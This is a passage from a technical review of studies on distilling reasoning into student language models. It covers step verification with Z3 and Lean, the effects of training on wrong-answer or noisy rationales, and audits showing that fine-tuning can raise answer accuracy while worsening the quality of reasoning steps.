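Accuracy rose considerably, but the share of unverified steps barely changed for two students and increased for Mistral. The student may retract some of these steps after writing the marker. Most of the training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test problems, so familiarity with the tasks may also explain some of the accuracy gain. Still, the rejected steps seem to have been useful, since a Qwen student trained without them had more unverified steps on every benchmark.

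### Exact labels for training PRMs

Translation errors can't affect the labels if the training problems are already in a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, use this approach, called FoVer, to label steps for PRMs. In one example, the given statements are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the task is to determine whether C follows. A model writes two steps:

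- A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
- B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

Z3 confirms the first step. It labels the second step faulty because it finds a case in which B is true, A implies B, and C is false. C does follow from the given statements, so an answer check would accept the solution even though the step cites the wrong rule.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 20,000 steps of this kind with Z3 and another 20,000 with Isabelle, a proof checker. The Isabelle steps came from formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. Half of all the steps were faulty. The team trained PRMs on these labels and tested them on the ordinary-language solutions in ProcessBench, measuring how likely a PRM is to score a random sound step above a random faulty one (chance is 50 percent). This probability rose from 67.4 to 77.3 percent for a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 75.9 to 85.8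 percent for one based on Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not comparable with the F1 scores in the previous section.

The effect on choosing answers was smaller. When the PRMs picked the best of seven solutions to each math problem, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 54.7 percent with the Llama version and from 64.8 to 66.2 percent with the Qwen version. Training on exact labels may also make a PRM too strict. In one solution that rounded 245/45 to 5.44, the Llama PRM's score for the step fell from 1.00 to 0.68, although the problem asked only for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.44. The PRM's score for an ordinary rationale is also still an estimate, even though the training labels are exact.

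### Checking mathematics in Lean

VeriCoT's logic handles linear arithmetic and simple relations, so it suits simple word problems better than olympiad algebra. Lean, a proof assistant, can express far more mathematics. A language model first writes the step as a theorem, such as "for all real numbers a, b and c, if a > b and b > c, then a > c". Another model searches for a proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference in it. The Safe system applies this method to individual steps of a rationale, but the coverage figures below are for final answers.

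In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether Lean could judge answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter translator, they obtained a proof of at least one candidate answer for 28 percent of the problems. On inspection, only about 43 percent of the proofs were faithful to the problem, which implies a faithful proof for about 12 percent of the problems. Others proved something true but irrelevant, or an empty statement such as X = X. A translator specialized for proofs raised the share of problems with at least one proved answer to 79 percent.

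A missing proof does not show that the answer is wrong. The translation may contain a syntax error, Lean's library may lack a necessary fact, or the search may run out of time. A filter that discards every unproved step would therefore favour mathematics that is easy to formalize.

For competition problems, newer systems have largely overcome the coverage problem. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtained a proof for all 93 problems from two years of AIME and the February 2026 round of HMMT, another student contest, with each of four models as the solver. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, it also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system needs many attempts because a judge has to accept each translation before the proof search begins. With a specialized translator, the first attempt succeeded for 42 percent of the AIME 2026 problems, and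 the rest took up to about 120 attempts each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, the first attempt succeeded for 66 percent, and the rest took at most six attempts each.

### When the translation repairs the error

Lean can guarantee only that the translated statement is true. Suppose a translator renders step 3 of the apple rationale as "30 − 5 − 10 = 15", leaving out the claim that there were 30 apples at noon. Lean can easily prove the equation, but the proof only confirms the arithmetic, which the calculator had already checked.

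*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether translators preserve errors. The researchers took sound steps from ProcessBench, made false versions of them, and had eight translators put both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proves the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the error, and if it refutes the translation of a sound step, the translator has introduced one. Cases the prover cannot decide count as neither, so the measured rates of both translation failures are lower bounds.

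Cornish and colleagues took a sound step about a real number x with 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing the number 45 to 51. In translating the altered step, a model called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any statement that begins "if 3ˣ = 5" is true whatever comes next, and Lean accepted the false step. Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number when it translated the original step.

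All four translators fine-tuned for this task often corrected errors silently, and the ones that translated correct steps best did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors much less often. Most earlier tests used only correct statements, so they could not reveal the problem. The translator that scores best on such a test may therefore let the most faulty steps through when a developer uses it to filter rationales.

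A judge that compares the translation with the original can remove many of these errors. Leang and colleagues tested one on 30 AIME problems with a specialized translator. Without the judge, their system returned 11 proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. With it, the system returned 19, all for right answers. The judge is a language model, so this part of the check is not exact. It compares only the problem and the answer with the Lean statement and does not check the rationale.

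A correct proof of the answer can therefore accompany a faulty rationale. In the olympiad solutions, Leang and colleagues found gaps between the written explanation and the formal proof, and added another judge to compare the two. Lean checks only the formal proof, but the student trains on the written explanation during SFT.

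## Accuracy after fine-tuning on faulty rationales

Checking the steps in a large dataset costs money and removes some sound rationales along with the faulty ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy a student model loses if the faulty rationales stay in. In several experiments the loss was small, even when every training rationale ended in a wrong answer. The loss was much larger when the errors affected the whole method.

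### Human, right-answer and wrong-answer solutions

Chandra and colleagues, who published the course-counting example, trained student models on human-written solutions, on Gemma 2 27B solutions with right answers, and on Gemma 2 27B solutions with wrong answers. Gemma generated 64 solutions to each training problem. When a problem had solutions with both right and wrong answers, the team picked one of each at random.

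They used four collections of problems: MATH, GSM8K, short Python tasks from MBPP, and Countdown. In Countdown, the student has to combine three or four given numbers into an equation with a given result. It has no human-written solutions. The students had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and went through their training set ten times. These are the best scores from each setup, in percent:

| Test | Student | Untuned, four examples in the prompt | Human-written | Right answers | Wrong answers |
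|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 47 | 45 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 38 | 21 |
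| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 34 | 18 |

Training on wrong-answer solutions gave higher accuracy than training on human-written ones in every row that has both. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 and GSM8K, where it was already strong and fine-tuning made little difference. It solved 53 percent of MATH500 before training and 52 to 56 percent afterwards.

On Countdown, training on right answers roughly doubled the score compared with training on wrong ones. One task is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A right answer is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, while the printed wrong answer is 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. A Countdown answer is itself the calculation, so checking it verifies the method as well as the result. On MATH, by contrast, a solution can use a good method and still reach a wrong answer because of a slip in the last line.

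To see how often this happens, Chandra and colleagues inspected ten solutions of each kind from two teachers:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, fully correct | 6 | 8 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, minor problems | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer, fully incorrect | 4 | 3 |

One of the wrong-answer solutions with a minor problem counts the integers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. It correctly reduces the task to counting numbers of the form 24k + r, with r from 0 to 5, but it misses one value for r = 5 and answers 24 instead of 25. The solution gives a student model four sound steps and one miscount to train on. Ten solutions per group are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the two kinds of training set had similar effects because both contain a mixture of sound and faulty steps.

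### How far the comparison can be trusted

Gemma-2-2B consistently scored higher on MATH500 after training on wrong-answer solutions than after training on human-written ones. Over five runs with different random seeds, its best scores averaged 16.2 percent with human-written solutions, 18.3 percent with wrong-answer solutions and 22.3 percent with right-answer solutions. Wrong-answer solutions also beat human-written ones by 2 or 3 points in all six combinations of batch size and learning rate that the team tried. But 2 points is only ten of the 500 test problems, and repeated training runs do not show how the result would change with other problems.

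Reporting the best score, which means choosing the most favourable result on the test itself, is a greater problem for Llama-3.1-8B. Its best score was 23 percent after training on wrong answers and 19 percent after training on human-written solutions. Chandra and colleagues also publish average scores, and there the order reverses, with 15 percent for wrong answers and 17 percent for human-written solutions.

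The GSM8K result comes from small training sets. Gemma 2 27B rarely fails at grade-school problems, so the team found wrong answers for only 594 of them and cut the other sets to the same size. Gemma-2-2B scored 2 points higher when trained on wrong answers than on right ones, but the average scores are 30 percent for both.

The problems in the wrong-answer set also tend to be harder, because the teacher must have failed each one at least once. For MATH, the team had right answers to 5,809 of the 7,500 problems and wrong answers to 6,076, which implies that the teacher never solved about 1,700 problems in 64 attempts. Only the wrong-answer set could include those problems. Harder problems can make better training data. When Guha and colleagues selected math and code questions by estimated difficulty or by the length of a model's response, average scores were about 4 to 6 points higher than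 with random selection. Some of the benefit of the wrong-answer set may therefore come from its harder problems, which would hide part of the damage from its errors.

The MBPP sets come closer to a fair comparison, because 250 of the 354 right-answer programs solve tasks that are also in the wrong-answer set. All three students scored higher after training on the right-answer set than on the wrong-answer set, by 2 to 6 points. The test has only 200 tasks, so a 2-point difference is four tasks.

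Finally, the scores for mathematics count only final answers. A student that learned to reach right answers by unsound steps would get full credit.

### Solutions that are wrong throughout

Chandra and colleagues also prompted the 27-billion-parameter teacher to write solutions in which every step uses invented formulas and incorrect reasoning. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies 24/32 by the square root of 24 and then by 4, and divides by the cube root of 4 to get 9.26.

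The team mixed such solutions with right-answer solutions to MATH problems and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

| Training set | MATH500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |

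Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate error rates, because the student trained on 25 percent flawed solutions did about as well as the one trained on human-written solutions. However, it scored 5 points lower than the student trained only on solutions with right answers. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 23 to 8 percent, the three mixtures would score about 19, 16 and 12 percent, and their actual scores were the same or slightly lower. The results therefore don't show a share of flawed solutions below which accuracy holds up.

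Training on flawed solutions alone also left the student, Gemma-2-2B, less accurate than it was before fine-tuning, when it solved 12 percent of the problems with no examples in the prompt and 17 percent with four. The ordinary wrong answers did much less harm, about as much as replacing a quarter of the right-answer solutions with flawed ones.

### Wrong answers in longer rationales

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with newer models and more rationales. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. An answer check divided the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and the team trained student models from the Qwen and Llama families on each set.

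On five math tests, student models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. Their improvement over the untuned model was 94.7 percent as large. Average scores on tests of science, coding and general reasoning differed by about a point, sometimes in favour of the models trained on wrong answers. Both training sets come from the same pool of problems, but the wrong-answer set is 16 percent larger and presumably draws more heavily on the harder problems.

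Yu, Liang and colleagues then tested the students on the training problems. After training on wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on these problems rose from 13.1 to 34.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent after training on right answers. If the student had memorized the wrong answers, it should have done badly on this test. The team concludes that students mainly learn how to work through a problem, such as by breaking it into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply this to knowledge they already have.

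The loss was larger in an earlier experiment with a bigger student. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long rationales from QwQ-32B-Preview. Its average on four math tests rose from 56.7 to 66.3 percent when the rationales had right answers, and to 63.1 percent when they had wrong ones. The 3.2-point difference is a third of the improvement from training on right answers. Most of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where the scores were 40 and 30 percent, a gap of three problems out of 30.

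Adding wrong-answer rationales to a small set of right-answer ones can also improve accuracy. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 512 right-answer rationales, and it averaged 20.4 percent on the five math tests. Adding five wrong-answer rationales for each right-answer one raised the average to 26.4 percent. This also gave the student six times as much text, so the result does not show that wrong-answer rationales are as good as the same number of additional right-answer ones. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer rationales grew.

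### Training sets with and without an answer filter

Developers usually choose between using everything the teacher wrote and using a filtered set, rather than between sets with only right or only wrong answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared full and filtered sets in *Hint Tuning*, while teaching a reasoning model to write shorter rationales. They trained the model on either 1,000 of its own rationales, some of them shortened, or only the 421 of those that had right answers.

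| Training set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 unfiltered rationales | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 with right answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 unfiltered rationales, different tags around the reasoning | 56.6% | 43.3% |

The student trained on the unfiltered set scored higher on both tests. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because removing wrong answers mostly removed long, exploratory rationales for hard problems, so the student had fewer examples of how to work on such problems for a long time. The standard deviation of rationale length fell from about 36,300 to 8,300 tokens after filtering.

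The numbers are weak evidence. The unfiltered set is more than twice as large, and the results table doesn't include a random sample of 421 rationales for comparison. Size may not explain the whole difference, since another student model in the study gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024 when its training set grew from 500 to 1,000 examples. But each test has only 30 problems, so the unfiltered set's advantage is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. Substituting random words for the tags that mark the reasoning changed the scores by 6.6 and 10 points, in opposite directions.

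The scores in this comparison are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests one attempt per problem. In the main experiment, which averaged 16 attempts, the full method scored 59.4 percent on AIME and 32.7 percent on HMMT with what appears to be the same 4-billion-parameter model. That HMMT score is almost the same as the 33.3 percent scored by the model trained on the filtered set. The apparent 20-point benefit on HMMT of keeping wrong answers could therefore be largely chance. Training on either set also lowered AIME accuracy below the untuned model's, though the rationales became much shorter.

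Guha and colleagues ran a better controlled test for their OpenThoughts data. They generated 63,200 solutions, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 of the remaining solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter student. These are the averages on three math tests:

| Filter | Math average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 solutions | 65.6 | 0.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 0.9 |
| Removing long paragraphs | 64.5 | 0.9 |
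| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 1.1 |
| Removing solutions not in English | 63.1 | 1.0 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 61.4 | 1.1 |

Accuracy was 3.4 points lower after fine-tuning on verified solutions than on a random selection of the same size, a difference of more than two standard errors. A model judged the solutions, so the filter may have removed sound ones that the model could not confirm. Checking against trusted reference answers would avoid this problem, but either method would remove more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, which may also have lowered the score.

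The choice of teacher affected accuracy more than any filter did. The math average was 64.8 with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, 71.6 with QwQ-32B, and 49.0 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

### Evidence from verified datasets

Some of the strongest student models were trained on data that had passed an answer check. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), Tian, Ji and colleagues collected 1.89 million questions, about 30 percent of them in mathematics, and had three teacher models each answer every question until the response passed automatic verification. They then trained one copy of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each teacher's responses.

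| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Perplexity of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3% | 72.2% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4% | 62.2% | 93.9% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 52.8% | 95.8% | 2.9 |

Tian and colleagues credit high-quality, verified rationales for these results. The experiment shows that students trained on verified rationales can reach high accuracy, but it did not test unverified responses from the same teachers, so it cannot show how much verification contributed. All three datasets passed the same kind of check, yet the students differed by 19 points on AIME 2025, so much of a rationale's value as training data depends on something other than whether its answer is right.

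Comparisons that kept the same teacher give more direct evidence that training on right answers helps. In these, students trained on rationales with right answers were more accurate on Countdown, on MBPP, in the five repeated runs on MATH500, and on average in both experiments with longer rationales. Students trained on data that Feng and colleagues filtered with VeriCoT were also slightly more accurate than students trained on random selections, though the questions were about logic and biomedicine, not math.

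### Correctness and closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak results of human-written solutions to the distance between those solutions and the text the student itself would be likely to write. The loss at the start of training, a rough measure of this distance, was 0.86 for the human-written solutions and about 0.6 for each set that Gemma 2 27B wrote. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also lists unfamiliar expression, missing steps and needless elaboration among the reasons a rationale with a right answer may teach poorly.

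To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase the human-written solutions without changing their logic:

| Student and test | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 30% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 46% |

The 9-billion-parameter student scored higher after training on paraphrased human solutions than after training on the teacher's own right-answer solutions, which led to 34 percent accuracy. This suggests that correct content and familiar wording both help. But paraphrasing the MATH solutions only slightly lowered their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, from 3.996 to 3.873. Some of the gain may instead come from the format. In the published example, the paraphrase adds a closing line with the exact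 wording specified in the test prompt, and the human solution has no such line.

Other studies found a similar advantage for familiar text. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on several tests. Fan and colleagues got better results by training a model on its own rationales than on DeepSeek-R1's, again on their two small tests. Tian and colleagues found that the text with the lowest perplexity in their comparison produced the best student.

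Closeness to the student's own writing does not make up for errors, however. The entirely flawed solutions had almost the same starting loss as the right-answer ones, 0.59 against 0.57, but the student scored 8 percent after training on them instead of 23. Gemma-2-2B also did not learn best from its own solutions, which should be the closest to its writing. It reached only 15 percent after training on its own wrong answers, 2 points below its result with human-written solutions, and 19 percent after training on its own right answers, compared with 23 percent for the larger teacher's. In the study by Tian and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's text was slightly more predictable than Qwen3's but produced a much weaker student on AIME, so perplexity did not predict the order of these other two teachers either.

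### Slips that stay local and errors that spread

The effect of an error depends partly on whether later steps use it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, tested this with rationales that a program generated for arithmetic and for finding the median of a list. They added two kinds of error, which they call static and dynamic noise. These invented solutions to 47 + 38 show the difference:

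- Static: 7 + 8 = 13, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Answer: 85.
- Dynamic: 7 + 8 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Answer: 83.

With static noise, the program computes the whole solution correctly and then changes some of the text, so the incorrect 13 does not affect later steps. With dynamic noise, the program introduces the error during the computation and continues from the wrong value.

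Havrilla and Iyer trained Pythia-410m, a small model, on 20,000 examples per task. It learned addition perfectly even when static noise corrupted 70 percent of the digits in every rationale, and failed only at 90 percent. Dynamic noise did more damage. The model failed on every task when dynamic noise changed more than half of the newly computed numbers. In the median-finding task, a rate above 30 percent kept it from learning to divide by two reliably. Dynamic noise also made some rationales much longer, which may have added to the difficulty.

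Li, Cao and colleagues found a similar tolerance for wrong digits in a model almost 80 times as large. They altered their right-answer rationales in several ways before training:

| Change | A third of the steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling steps | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleting steps | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replacing steps with ones from other solutions | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

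The untuned model averaged 56.7 percent on the four math tests, and training on the unaltered rationales raised the average to 66.3 percent. Shuffling all the steps in the rationales eliminated this gain, and replacing all the steps made the model much worse than it was before training. The average was still 64.2 percent when 50 percent of the digits were randomized and 62.0 percent when 70 percent were, but it fell to 2.7 percent when every digit was randomized.

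A short calculation helps to explain this sudden collapse. Suppose a share c of the digits is replaced by random digits from 0 to 9. In a given place, the probabilities of the true digit and of any particular false one are

$$P(\text{true digit}) = 1 - c + \frac{c}{10}, \qquad P(\text{each false digit}) = \frac{c}{10}$$

At c = 0.7, the true digit appears with probability 0.37 and each other digit with probability 0.07. The true digit is still about five times as common as any other, so a student that learns the frequencies in the data will usually write it. At c = 1, all ten digits are equally common, and the text no longer contains any information about the right one. The calculation leaves out the corruption of earlier digits, which makes the true digit harder to work out and may be why Havrilla and Iyer's small student already failed at 90 percent.

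Unlike random digits, errors in real rationales follow patterns. A teacher that misunderstands a rule will make the same mistake on many similar problems, so the false step may be the most common continuation in the data. The notebook rationale, which adds a number to a price, contains this kind of error. Experiments with random digits are therefore weak evidence of how a teacher's systematic mistakes would affect a student.

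Dynamic noise resembles real errors more closely, but Havrilla and Iyer used extreme amounts of it. The wrong-answer rationales that Wang, Singh and colleagues examined had about five defects each and came from a collection that averaged 154 steps per rationale. Steps after an error may also be valid inferences from the wrong value. These may be the reasons student models lose little accuracy from training on ordinary wrong-answer rationales, even though errors that spread are more harmful.

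### When an answer check helps

An answer check is most useful when the teacher can solve nearly all the problems, because the developer can then replace a wrong-answer rationale with a right-answer one for the same problem, needing only some extra attempts. On tasks like Countdown, where the answer contains the method, the check also removes almost all solutions with a failed method. It catches many errors that spread to later steps, since these usually change the final result. It misses local slips, but these seem to do less harm.

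Filtering by final answer is more likely to discard useful data when the teacher often fails. The filter then removes hard problems altogether, along with the longest rationales. Wrong-answer rationales may still contain many sound steps, and *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) found on GSM8K that they can remain useful if their intermediate reasoning is valid. When only a few hundred rationales reach the right answer, adding wrong-answer ones may be better than training on the small set alone. Adding them to a dataset as large as OpenMathReasoning would probably matter much less, except on problems where no solution passed the filter.

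The answer check is also less useful if a model supplied the reference answer or decides which solutions pass, or if the teacher was given the answer before writing its solution. *Stepwise-Querying* cites experiments by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which rationales from a teacher that had been given the answer harmed student models, even after answer filtering. This happened mainly when the prompt told the teacher to argue toward the given answer.

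A developer could keep only the rationales that reach the right answer for problems where the teacher produced any. For the remaining problems, the developer could add wrong-answer rationales if a step check finds their reasoning mostly sound. Testing this would require comparing training sets with the same problems and the same amount of text, using many more than 30 test questions.

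## The quality of the reasoning a fine-tuned model writes

Accuracy tests score only the final answer, so a higher score doesn't show that a student model's written reasoning has improved. In a detailed audit of responses to medical questions, fine-tuning on a strong teacher's rationales made a student's answers more accurate but its reasoning steps worse. The evidence from mathematics is more limited, and the effect there is smaller.

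### When a model stops using its own steps

The experiments in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* show how faulty steps can separate a model's answers from its written reasoning. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on two million short calculations such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

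The first expression is the problem, the second is the only written step, and the last number is the answer. Numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for the three parts, f₁ for the multiplication and f₂ for the final addition or subtraction, the chain is consistent when

$$e_2 = f_1(e_1) \quad\text{and}\quad e_3 = f_2(e_2)$$

The researchers then corrupted some examples without changing the answer. Problem noise replaces one of the two factors with a random number, and step noise replaces the product in the written step. Step noise alone could turn the example into 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. Like a false-positive rationale, this has a wrong step but a correct answer.

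One experiment tested whether a trained model used its written step by replacing the product in that step and checking whether the answer changed. When the altered step reads "50 − 19", a model that uses it answers 31, while one that ignores it and works from the problem still answers 96.

| Problem noise | Step noise | What the trained model relied on |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The written step |
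| 10% | 1% | The written step |
| 10% | 10% | Both, with a nearly random guess if they disagreed |
| 1% | 10% | The problem, ignoring the written step |

The relative rates of the two kinds of noise explain most of this pattern. With 1 percent problem noise and 10 percent step noise, a mismatch is about 11 times as likely to come from a corrupted step as from a corrupted problem (0.10 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.90), so the model gets more answers right if it relies on the problem. The odds are reversed in the second row, and in the third the two sources are equally likely.

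In the first row, both methods fit the data perfectly, so the odds do not explain the result. The proposed reason is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Working from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed to work from the problem. Consistent with this, models tolerated more step noise when the researchers made the problems longer but kept the written step as simple as before.

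For each level of problem noise, the models kept using the written step until step noise passed a threshold, after which their reliance on it fell sharply. This threshold was higher than the problem noise, so the models still used the step when it was slightly less reliable than the problem.

Longer training also made the model more likely to switch from relying on the written step to relying on the problem. In the run with 1 percent problem noise and 10 percent step noise, the model first based its answers on the step and reached about 90 percent accuracy. It later based them on the problem and reached about 99 percent. If it also learned to write false steps as often as they appeared in the data, about one chain in ten would contain a false step, but the model would still almost always give the right answer.

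Real math datasets resemble this last case in that their problems usually contain fewer errors than their rationales. But a student model can ignore the steps it writes only if it can find the answer without them. That is easy when a problem takes two operations and much harder for a competition problem, unless the student has memorized the answer or can guess it. The noise in the experiment was also random, unlike a teacher model's mistakes.

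### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, evaluated the reasoning steps of a full-sized language model before and after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote rationales for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on those rationales. The original and fine-tuned models then both answered each of 1,273 test questions 64 times.

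| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, majority vote over 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| False steps, according to a model judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| The same, where both versions of the student answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| False steps, according to a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The judge was Kimi-K2.6, another language model. It read one step at a time, along with the question, the options and the correct answer, and labelled the step correct, false or uncertain. It was not given the rest of the rationale, so a persuasive overall argument could not influence it. Its prompt also included an instruction to ignore tone and confidence. The percentages exclude uncertain steps, which were about 9 percent of the total.

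After training, the student wrote shorter rationales, with an average of 7.0 steps instead of 8.8. But each rationale contained more false steps, about 3.2 on average compared with 2.4 before.

The improvement in answers came mostly from questions the student had nearly answered correctly before. Training corrected the majority vote on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159 improved cases, the correct option had previously come second. The share of correct individual attempts rose much less than majority-vote accuracy, from 71.4 to 76.2 percent, because a small shift between two options can change the winner of a vote.

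Jiang and colleagues cut the student's rationales off at different points and measured how probable its eventual answer already was. Before the first step, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 after training. So although the trained student's steps were less reliable, it settled on its answers later and had not simply begun to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards.

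### Checks on the medical result

A model judge might prefer one writing style or use the correct answer as a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues tested these and other explanations on the first 500 questions:

| Change to the audit | False steps before | False steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the correct answer from the judge | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Rewriting each version's steps in the other's style | 26.1% | 47.7% |
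| Dividing the text by sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Dividing the text into pieces of equal length | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| Using GLM-4-32B as the judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Using Hunyuan-A13B as the judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |

The rate of false steps rose in every version of the audit, but its level varied widely between versions. The last two judges also left more than half of the steps undecided. The evidence is therefore stronger for the increase than for the claim that half of the trained student's steps are false.

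For the human check, a clinical expert labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert also found the most errors in the trained student's steps and the fewest in the teacher's, and most of the flagged steps contained real medical mistakes. One expert's labels on 150 steps can support this order but can't give precise rates. The expert was much less critical of the teacher than Kimi was.

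### Why copied errors do not explain the increase

According to Kimi, the student's error rate was almost three times its teacher's, so the student probably did more than copy the teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues measured the teacher's rate on the test questions rather than on the training rationales, but the two rates would have to differ greatly for copying alone to explain the result.

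The student model appears to have learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. For example, a rationale might name the right kind of disease but rule out another disease for a false reason. Checking only the answer letter doesn't test whether such claims are true.

A comparison with a weaker teacher fits this explanation. When Qwen3-14B wrote the training rationales, the student's error rate rose to 41.1 percent, compared with 50.3 percent under the stronger teacher. In a separate test on 500 questions, 31.5 percent of Qwen3-14B's own steps were false, so it seems to have produced a student with a lower error rate despite making more errors itself than the stronger teacher. Qwen3-14B's style and knowledge were probably closer to the student's.

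Jiang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other students on 500 questions:

| Student | Right answers before | Right answers after | False steps before | False steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The exception was Mistral-7B, which started with so little medical ability that the teacher's rationales improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. The other students could already answer most questions, but apparently lacked the knowledge to support the detailed claims they had learned to make.

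*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) proposes another reason a clean teacher can produce a student with more errors. During training, the student learns to write each step after the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it writes each step after its own. Small differences in style can add up until the student is continuing from text unlike anything in its training data.

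*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar split between format and accuracy under a different training method, in which a teacher guides the student on text the student wrote. On chains of facts missing from its training, a 4-billion-parameter student followed the step-by-step format perfectly but got most of the facts wrong.

### Mathematics as a boundary case

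Jiang and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-8B student on the teacher's rationales for GSM8K. Here the judge checked for wrong arithmetic, invalid algebra, misused formulas and conclusions that did not follow.

| | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92.4% | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| False steps | 6.7% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Steps the judge could not decide | 0.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
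| False steps per solution | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The last row, calculated from the published counts, helps explain the increase. The student's solutions became shorter (6.3 steps on average instead of 8.9), so about the same number of errors made up a larger share of the text. The false share would have risen by 3.1 percentage points if all the undecided steps were correct, and by 15.9 if all were false.

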